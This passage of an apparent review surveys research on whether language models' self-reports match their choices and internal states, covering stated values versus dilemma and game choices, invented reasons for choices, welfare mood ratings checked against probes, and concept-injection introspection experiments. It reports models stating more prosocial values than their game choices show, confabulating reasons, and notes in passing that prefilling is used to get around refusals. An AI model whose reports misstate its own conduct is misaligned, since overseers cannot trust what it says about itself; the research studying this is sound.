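When the models had to choose one option every time, the correlation between their stated preferences and their choices varied widely between models. It generally rose when they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, for example from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the ranking. If a model clearly prefers truthfulness to creativity but has no settled preference between privacy and respect, forcing it to choose between the latter two adds noise.

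When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell close to zero or below it for many models. These models declined to take a side so often that too few decisions remained for a reliable ranking, so the low correlation doesn't mean that they had started to contradict their values. A study could therefore report a large or a small gap for the same model, depending on which answers it allowed.

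Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. A list of 16 values may be too abstract to settle a particular case.

The dilemmas only describe situations, and models can choose differently when they play games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences measured with dedicated questions to choices in three social dilemma games. The models' answers suggested more concern for others and the environment than their choices in the games did, which favoured their own payoff more.

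### Reported reasons and the reasons that fit the choices

A preference can also be a trade-off, such as how much worse it is to miss an illness than to diagnose one that isn't there. Suppose missing an illness is *r* times as costly as a false alarm, and the probability of illness is *p*. Ruling the illness out has an expected cost of *rp*, and diagnosing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Diagnosing is cheaper when

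*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*).

The model should diagnose the illness at any probability above 20% if *r* is 4, and above 5% if *r* is 19. A model that reports a ratio of 19 but rules out an illness that has a 10% probability isn't following the ratio it reported.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, checked this in four medical settings, where models could also defer the decision at a cost. They asked each model separately for the probability of illness, a decision and the costs it would use. They also worked out which costs best fitted the decisions. The table shows the share of decisions that each set of costs matched.

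| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the case | Costs fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some models also deferred nearly every time in some settings, which makes their decisions easy to fit. Even so, the reports from GPT-5 and DeepSeek predicted their decisions poorly. Llama's reports for the specific case did about as well as the fitted costs, mainly because the fitted costs did badly.

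Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and name the attribute that had mattered most. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute it identified as most important matched the one the language model named only 61.0% of the time.

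Many of those mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In a related comparison, the disagreement rate was 42% when the top two attributes mattered about equally and 11% when one clearly dominated. Freedman and Toni tested whether the language model or the statistical model was more accurate in 314 cases where they disagreed, by removing one attribute from the prompt. Removing the attribute the statistical model had identified changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the language model had named. This suggests that the named attribute often mattered, but usually less than the one the statistical model had identified.

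### Preferences that researchers trained in

Fitted weights are only estimates, and a model could do well by guessing what most people care about. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, reduced both problems by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100, and the character chose the flat with the higher weighted sum:

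score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where the *x* values are the flat's attributes on a common scale and the *w* values are the character's weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the character's attribute weights. They then used the models' choices between new options to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice as the character and to report how heavily they weighed each attribute.

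| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and the intended random weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the original model and weights in use | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights in use, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models hadn't learned the random preferences, so they had only general knowledge to draw on, and it barely helped them report the weights. General knowledge therefore can't explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation. Simulating one choice wouldn't be enough either, since knowing which flat the model would choose doesn't reveal five separate weights.

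For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about preferences that the models had without any fine-tuning. Here, then, training on reports can generalize beyond its examples, whereas the training on single answers barely improved predictions of rates.

Plunkett and colleagues don't say whether the models were introspecting. The reports concern Macbeth's preferences, and a model might use the same knowledge of Macbeth both to choose and to report preferences, as it does with Spider-Man. Alternatively, it might learn to choose like Macbeth and, separately, to describe him. Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking inside the model.

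### Testing whether a choice and a report share a source

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this with the same kind of task and an open model, Qwen3 32B. They trained an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed, on examples that contained only choices. At intervals, they measured decision performance, which is the correlation between the weights the model used in its choices and the intended weights, and faithfulness, which is the correlation between the weights it used and the weights it reported.

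The model learned to choose like the characters before it could accurately describe their preferences. After 1,000 training steps, its decision performance was 0.82, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate, and those of the 4B and 8B models ended up with negative correlations.

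Where preferences sit inside a model seems to affect how accurately the model reports them. When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, they found that the later version's preferences sat five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14B model's 40 layers. The model's reports became much more accurate than when they trained every layer, but training only later layers didn't help.

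They then looked for evidence that the report and the choice come from the same computation. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with one adapter in each pair on the early version of the model and the other on the late version. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same examples. The model chose well with every adapter, but its reports were accurate only in the late version.

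For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to the choice and to the numbers in the report. They compared the two lists of contributions using cosine similarity. Suppose an adapter has three parts, which contribute 0.8, 0.6 and 0 to the choice. If they contribute 0.6, 0.8 and 0 to the report, the similarity is 0.96. If only the third part contributes to the report, the similarity is 0.

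The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The adapter's contribution to the report peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Its contribution to the choice also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task came back. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

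Researchers can apply this test without understanding the report, which would be valuable for claims they can't check against behaviour. But the test can't yet show whether an individual report is trustworthy, because the two groups' similarity scores overlap. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer by an unrelated process.

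The comparison is also confounded, because every accurate reporter came from the late version of the model and every inaccurate one from the early version. The extra training might have raised the similarity for some other reason. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing the 100 original characters within the early version. Characters with more similar computation got more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, and its 95% interval (0.006 to 0.375) barely excluded zero.

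The long delay may be specific to Qwen. In Gemma 4 31B, reports either became accurate at the same time as choices or never became accurate, though the version with accurate reports also stored its preferences early. Qwen's delay also depended on answering immediately. In the one run that tested reasoning before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. These results concern five-attribute preferences of invented characters, and a model's own preferences may not have such a simple form.

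### When a readout of action is also an accurate description

For stated confidence, the descriptive and action-tendency accounts conflict because an answer can be false however ready the model is to stand by it. A stated preference isn't about a fact independent of the model's choices. If a model says that noise counts heavily against a washing machine, the statement is true if noise counts heavily when it chooses. A report drawn from the same representation as the choice both indicates how the model will act and accurately describes its preference. Evidence that a stated preference predicts choices therefore can't favour one account over the other.

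A self-report can match neither a model's action tendencies nor its internal states. The early version of Qwen, for example, mostly reported weighing factors differently from how it weighed them when choosing. A report that accurately describes a model's choices can also be irrelevant to its effort, because whatever guides the choices may not affect the effort.

The library could ask its model how much weight it gives a book's age relative to its reviews when recommending books. It could then vary both across otherwise identical requests and estimate the weights from the model's recommendations. If these match the reported weights, the library has reason to trust the model's reports about its recommendations. It would still need to test separately whether the model searches the catalogue more thoroughly for the kinds of books it favours.

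## Measuring a state before asking the model to rate it

Suppose the library's staff worry that abusive readers put its model in a bad state. The simplest check is to ask the model after each conversation how happy it is, from 0 to 9. But if it replies 7, they have nothing to compare the rating with. Staff can check an answer about Marie Curie by looking it up, and a stated preference by watching what the model chooses. To check a happiness rating, researchers need some measure of the model's internal state.

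In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed using such measures to help find out whether AI systems have conscious experiences, desires or other states that would make their treatment matter morally. With people, the main way to find out is to ask ("Are you in pain?"). Perez and Long considered the answers of the language models of 2023 spurious, but thought that training might produce something like introspection that would carry over to such questions. They suggested testing whether the resulting reports agree across contexts and between similar models, how confident and resilient they are, and whether evidence from inside the model corroborates them.

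### Self-ratings in welfare assessments

Anthropic already uses self-ratings to assess the welfare of its Claude models. *Section 5*, an unofficial summary of part of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes about 50 automated interviews on each of 17 aspects of the model's circumstances. The model rated its feelings as "mildly negative" in 43.2% of cases, and in 83% of the interviews it noted that its self-reports might be unreliable.

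Similar doubts appear in later models' self-reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, its June report on pre-release tests, records the model's repeated requests that Anthropic check its self-reports against its internal states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successor, Mythos 5.1, describes the model's view of its own circumstances as mildly positive. The model's most frequent stated concern was that it might answer positively only because it was trained to. That concern is also a self-report and could also come from training.

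Besides ratings, Anthropic looks at the distress its models express during training and use, and at which tasks they prefer. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the newest welfare assessment, which again includes automated interviews.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's self-rated sentiment was highly consistent across repeated interviews. The ratings are therefore unlikely to be random, but the interview itself could still be affecting them. If a question shifts the model's state the same way every time, the ratings will be consistent but inaccurate about the state the model was in beforehand.

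Recently read text can also change a model's ratings. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that this model put the chance that its own interests matter morally at 41%, then at 15% to 35% after Anthropic gave it the draft system card and internal documents. The change could be a reasonable response to new evidence. A rating of a present mood is different, because new documents shouldn't change the mood the model was in before reading them.

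### Reading the state on both sides of the question

The June card has a section on emotion probes during the interviews. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) point out in *Don't Ask* that earlier comparisons of this kind, including Anthropic's, took the internal measurement only after the question. Their own study took it both before and after the question.

They used eight open models: three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday, such as baking sourdough. The researchers chose the other forty to bring out a particular state, such as a user's job application failing again.

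The study covered four states: wellbeing (from sad to happy), interest (from bored to interested), focus (from distracted to focused) and impulsivity (from planning to impulsive). To build the wellbeing probe, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. They took the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, adjusted it for how much each activation normally varies, and used the result as the probe's direction. They built the other probes the same way.

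After every response, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9 and to reply with the number only. They asked in a copy of the conversation and then discarded the copy, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. To pick up changes too small to alter the digit, they averaged over the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

rating = 0 × *p*(0) + 1 × *p*(1) + … + 9 × *p*(9).

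A model that puts 0.6 on the digit 5 and 0.4 on the digit 6 gets a rating of 5.4.

### Testing the probes without the ratings

If ratings and probes disagree, the probes could be wrong. Martorell and Bianchi therefore tested the probes in two ways that don't involve ratings. In the first, they steered pairs of responses in opposite directions along a probe and asked another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which response sounded happier, more interested and so on. DeepSeek picked the right response 63% to 97% of the time across the 32 combinations of model and state, with a median of 82%.

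In the second, they told a model mid-conversation to respond "in the happiest way possible", or in the opposite way, and removed the instruction before reading the probe. The probe score was higher for the happier (or more interested, focused or impulsive) response in all 32 combinations, and clearly so in 31.

Both tests show that the probes pick up the tone of what a model writes. Tone may not be the state that a welfare assessment needs to measure, since a model can write a sad letter of condolence without being in a sad state. Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes may measure expressed affect, but argue that a rating that doesn't follow even the affect of the model's last response is a poor measure of affect. The ratings might still follow some deeper state that the probes miss, but showing this would require another internal measure.

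### What the ratings followed

Over the ten turns, the ratings rose for all four states, by 0.30 to 0.86 points on average. The probe scores measured before the rating question also rose for impulsivity, but they fell for wellbeing, interest and focus by about a third to two thirds of a standard deviation.

The researchers then removed these trends to see whether a higher probe score still went with a higher rating. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changed for each one-standard-deviation increase in the probe score, averaged over the eight models.

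| Where they read the probe | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response before the question, averaged | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| First token of that response | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| First token of the reply to the question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| First token of the next ordinary response, with no rating question | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

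The main comparison is between the first and third rows. Before the question, 13 of the 32 combinations had a clear positive link, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. After the question, 19 had a clear positive link, and the average was 13.6%. These averages overstate the overall result because they leave out the combinations without a clear positive link. Across all 32, the probe explained an average of 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

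The first row averages over a whole response while the third uses a single token, so the difference between them might come from the kind of reading and not from the question. The other two rows control for this. Like the third row, they use single tokens at the start of a response, but they show links about as weak as the first row's. Single tokens are also not too noisy to be useful, since in 29 of the 32 combinations the probe score at a response's first token clearly rose and fell with the score over the rest of the response.

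The higher figures after the question have their own weakness, because the researchers took the reading at the same token where the model computes its rating. As Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, the probe may partly be picking up the digit the model is about to write. Some of the 13.6% may therefore come from comparing the rating with itself.

### How far the question moves the reading

To measure the effect of asking, the researchers compared the reply to the rating question with the model's next response in the original conversation:

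displacement = (average score after the question − average score without it) / standard deviation without it.

If the probe score averages 10 without the question, with a standard deviation of 2, and 3.8 after it, the displacement is (3.8 − 10) / 2 = −3.1. The median size of the displacement was very large, at 3.1 standard deviations. But a question about the length of the last response, which doesn't mention feelings, also moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations.

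All six questions had effects of similar size, and on average they moved the scores in the same direction, towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the questions' shared format. Each one required a bare number as the answer, and the instructions used to build the "bored" end of the interest probe included keeping responses minimal. The model may therefore score as bored on this probe just because it is about to write one digit, and interest did shift the most, by about 5 standard deviations. Researchers could test this by asking the model for the answer to a sum as a single digit. If the scores moved just as far, the cause would be the short reply, not the request for a rating.

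The question also changed which conversations scored high and which scored low, so researchers couldn't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score. The scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary responses had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation between the next ordinary response and the reply to a question about feelings was only 0.12, and for the question about length it was 0.15.

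The correlation between the rating and the score after the question grew from 0.14 on the first turn to 0.30 on the last four, so the question didn't completely remove the effect of the earlier conversation.

### Steering before and after the question

Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models along the probes to test whether the ratings depend on the probed states. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. The average effect was 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other states. In the two smallest Llama models, they tried 20 random directions of the same strength for each state. The probe direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of the eight cases, so some of the smaller effects may come from disturbing the model in general.

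That steering covered the conversation and the question together. In Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers also steered each part separately.

| State | Change in rating, steering throughout | Steering only before the question | Steering from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

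Except for focus, changing the state before the question had almost no effect on the model's ratings. Steering only the last response changed no rating by more than 0.05 points, although it moved the probe score for that response by 9 to 16 times its usual spread. The model could have attended to that response when rating itself, but it seems to have barely done so.

The rating therefore seems to draw on the model's state as it produces its reply, which may differ from the state the library wanted to know about. In one sense the report isn't false, because the question was how happy the model is "right now", and the model has already read the question by the time it replies. Similarly, a cold thermometer cools a small amount of warm water and then correctly shows the lower temperature. Asking instead how the model had felt while writing its last response barely helped. The link with the state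 before the question rose by at most 0.05 and never exceeded 0.11.

### Whether the rating is about the state it names

Even after the question, the rating of a state had its strongest link with that state's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, so the thermometer comparison is too generous. Picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had a link of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Similarity between the probes explained little of this overlap.

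The four ratings were also correlated with each other (0.23 on average), while the four probe scores taken after the question were almost uncorrelated (0.02). A model that rated its happiness high tended to rate its interest high too, regardless of its probe scores.

The ratings weren't very specific to the model either. Its rating of its own state was linked almost as strongly to its rating of how the user seemed (0.27 to 0.38, depending on the state) as to its rating of how "the assistant" seemed (0.31 to 0.44). For focus, the link with the user was stronger. If the library's model rates its happiness at 3 after an abusive conversation, the rating may mostly reflect how unhappy the reader seemed.

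### How far the result extends

The models in the study are small compared with the ones Anthropic interviews. The larger models in the study were no better at reporting the state they were in before the question, and their ratings were no more specific to the state they named. They did distinguish themselves from the user more clearly, and the question shifted their states slightly less. These trends rest on seven models from two families, all run in compressed form. The models also had to answer immediately and saw only one wording of each question, while an interview may let a model discuss its circumstances before rating its state.

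The results also differ from those for stated confidence, which in Gemma 3 27B drew partly on a state formed before any request for a rating. Mood ratings may work differently because a model is more likely to evaluate an answer it has just given than to keep a record of its mood. But Martorell and Bianchi tested steering separately before and after the question only in a model with 3 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B was among their eight models, so repeating the test in it would show whether the difference comes from the kind of report or from the model.

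## Testing access to internal states by altering them

Mood ratings are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what state the model was in. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering the model's activations to create a known state. They leave the text unchanged and ask the model whether it notices anything. If its answers differ between altered and unaltered runs, the difference must come from inside the model. Such differences are the strongest evidence that some self-reports reflect internal states.

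### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested nine Claude models this way, using a form of steering called concept injection. Lindsey found a direction for a concept such as "bread" by comparing the model's activations for requests about different words, then added it at one layer:

altered activations = original activations + strength × direction.

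In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network. They then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. They began the injection just before that question and continued it while the model replied.

In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. When 50 randomly chosen words were injected, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report an injection before mentioning the word, name the concept correctly and stay coherent. The report had to come first because a steered model tends to mention the injected word anyway, and could then infer the injection from its own text. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported the injection.

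Injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 and 4. The model usually failed to detect weaker injections. Stronger ones made it write about the injected concept. For example, when "vegetables" was injected, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

With these rates, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose a model reports 20% of injections, never raises a false alarm, and receives an injection in half the trials. After a "no", the chance that it received an injection is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%, only slightly below the original 50%.

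To test whether the injections just made the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model didn't say "yes" more often. Another possibility was that the model claimed to detect something so that it could talk about the injected concept. But when the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

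The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies contained any hint of awareness of the injected concept.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

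| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | The model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description | The model calls itself a "transformer-based language model" because training taught it to |
| Internality | The state affects the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written | The model infers from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it |
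| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it | The model begins "I am thinking about" and then an injected urge makes it write "love" |

Concept injection can test the first two criteria directly, because the experimenter knows what the state was and can change it. Requiring the model to report the injection before naming the word addresses the third. The evidence for the fourth is indirect. A direction for "bread" might make a model write "bread", but to answer "yes" to a question about injections, the model has to do something further with that state. Lindsey doesn't claim to have found the representation that the fourth criterion requires, and warns that other details in the replies, such as how the injected thought felt, may be made up.

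### Disowning words the model didn't choose

Users can sometimes write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. People often do this to get around refusals, but Lindsey used it to study how a model judges whether part of its reply was intentional.

Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then filled in a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

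A model could detect that it didn't choose the prefilled word "bread" by rereading the sentence and judging that it would never have given that answer. Or it could use its activations from before the reply, which contain information about what it was going to say. To test which method Opus 4.1 uses, Lindsey left the text unchanged and injected the direction for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and in some cases its replies described the word as intended and gave an invented reason why bread had come to mind.

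The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. Injecting the direction for a different word didn't produce the same drop, so the concept had to match the prefilled word. Injecting the matching direction after the reply, during the question about intention, didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection hadn't overwritten what it read. The injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities seem to use different mechanisms.

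The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so the model can't have based its changed answer on the transcript alone. It must have used a state from before the word appeared. If that state records what the model was about to say, then "I didn't mean to say that" accurately reports an earlier action tendency.

However, the injection covered the sentence rather than the point where the model would have replied. With "bread" active throughout the sentence, the model may have treated bread as a natural association, and therefore as probably its own answer. It would still be using its earlier activations, but as evidence of how it had read the sentence, not of what it had planned to say. Injecting the concept only at the last token before the reply would help to separate the two.

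In the same experiment, Opus 4.1 said it had chosen a word that it hadn't, and explained why. A model's answer to "did you mean to do that?" may therefore depend on a real internal record even when the reason it gives is invented.

### Tasks that a model can solve from the text

Singh and colleagues challenge two kinds of evidence for introspection. The first comes from experiments in which a model learns to predict labels derived from its own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues, for example, measured a model's activations along one direction for many sentences and labelled each sentence high or low. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. They took its success as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

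But the sentences alone may also be enough to predict the labels. Some labels came from a probe trained to tell ethical from unethical acts, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", and a model can learn that pattern without using information about its activations. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its direction had no obvious meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

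For other labels, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the numbers that represent the input words before the model's layers process them. These classifiers did at least as well as the models. They also matched the models in a test of conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and a claim in the prompt, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted how strongly it held the true belief with 48% accuracy, while a classifier given only "France" and "Rome" reached 57%.

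That classifier had 450 training examples and the model had only 30, so the comparison wasn't a fair test of their relative ability. The classifiers show that the text contains enough information to solve the task, so a model's success isn't evidence of privileged access. The shuffled-label result is harder to interpret, because a model might be able to monitor meaningful states but not arbitrary directions.

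### Confusing altered activations with altered prompts

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same, but Singh and colleagues ask what the model detects. In Lindsey's experiment, only the injected trials contained anything unusual, so a model that detected a change to its activations would have given the same answers as one that detected only that something was odd.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection. It never reported one in trials with neither an injection nor the obsessive prompt.

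Gemma did not have the option to answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. The next table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers when it had that option, for one of the two wordings tested.

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

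When there was an injection, Llama was almost as likely to attribute the irregularity to the prompt. It also did little better than chance with the other wording. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity, and that there is no evidence that the reports track changes to activations specifically.

The table is weaker evidence against introspection than this might suggest. Llama usually failed to report the obsessive prompt, which was in plain text, so some of its errors are unrelated to access to internal states. A strange prompt also changes the model's activations, so a model that notices the resulting state but gets its cause wrong still has some access to the state. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not know where a state came from.

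The layer of the injection may matter too. In the main tests, Llama best detected injections at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. A change that early passes through almost all the processing that text does, so it may be harder for the model to distinguish from a change in the prompt. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models, so it is unknown how Opus 4.1 would do on their test.

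### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Qwen3 235B detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7% at its best layer. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But at every layer, both named the right concept much less often than they detected an injection, in at most 13.9% of trials for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. All these rates exclude incoherent replies.

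Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it. They seem instead to have detected that something had happened and given a stock answer when asked what it was.

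Three further experiments separated noticing a change from naming it. In one, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept word. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by 11.4 at the layers where it helped most. In another, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but with injections at later layers it mentioned the concept much less often. In the third, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and its correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

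This suggests that when a model names the concept, it often does so because the ongoing injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Lindsey's 20% figure includes only trials in which the model also named the concept, so in some of them the model may have really detected the injection but named the concept because of ordinary steering.

Lederman and Mahowald also found a bias towards "yes" that Lindsey's unrelated questions might have missed. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. Even at a setting where it was more likely to report its own, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such settings it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, so the bias doesn't account for the whole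 effect, though some of its "yes" answers clearly had nothing to do with introspection.

### The mechanism that holds back a report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the computation Gemma 3 27B uses to detect injections. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one kind of content. Gemma detected about 39% of injections at the setting they chose.

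One group of features, called gates, pushes the model towards answering "no" and is most active when there is no injection. Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, respond to disturbances in particular directions and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". Restoring 200 gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed activity into trials with no injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of cases.

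Restoring the gates had a smaller effect on naming. It lowered the model's rate of correct naming from 57.7% to 46.2% when the researchers forced the reply to begin by claiming a detection. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting and naming are largely separate.

A result from Macar and colleagues also counts against the idea that some concepts just happen to point in a "yes" direction. If detection depended on a single direction, pushing one way along it might produce a "yes", but pushing the opposite way shouldn't. For pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, they took the difference between the two concepts' directions and injected it once each way. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

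Training affects what the model reports. Before assistant training, Gemma reported detecting an injection about as often when there was none (42.3% of the time) as when there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training that compared preferred answers with rejected ones. Training on the preferred answers alone didn't have this effect.

The trained habit of answering "no" also keeps the model from reporting some of what it detects. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations linked to refusing requests. At a lower strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added to the model's activations, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms, apparently by making the model more likely to report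 what it already registered.

### Whether to report and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, set three smaller models a task that doesn't depend on interpreting their replies. Each prompt listed ten numbered words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or did nothing, and the model had to give the word's number or answer "none". They scaled the injection to the activations at that word:

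altered activations = original activations + strength × length of the original activations × direction.

The direction has length 1. At a strength of 5, the injected vector is therefore five times as long as the activations it disturbs.

| Model | Right word, concept injected | Right word, random direction injected | "None", nothing injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 96.7% |
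| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% |

The models did much better with concepts than the 10% they would get by guessing among the ten words, but random directions of the same size produced no more reports than doing nothing. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large disturbance. However, they compared the 300 concepts that each model located best with unselected random directions, so the models may just be sensitive to some disturbances and not others.

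They then looked at the separate units, called heads, that carry out attention. Thirty-two "gate heads" affected whether the model reported anything, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which word it named. To separate these roles, they copied the gate heads' output from a trial with an injection at one word and the router heads' output from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' trial in 38% to 40% of cases and the word from the gate heads' trial in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their normal, uninjected output, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still supplied a location.

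Zou and colleagues argue that this supports Lindsey's fourth criterion, because the model doesn't turn the disturbance directly into an answer. But a burglar alarm can have one circuit that controls whether it sounds and another that shows which window is open. The separation shows that the report takes more than one step. It doesn't show that the model represents its states as states, which Singh and colleagues require.

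### How easy the information is to find

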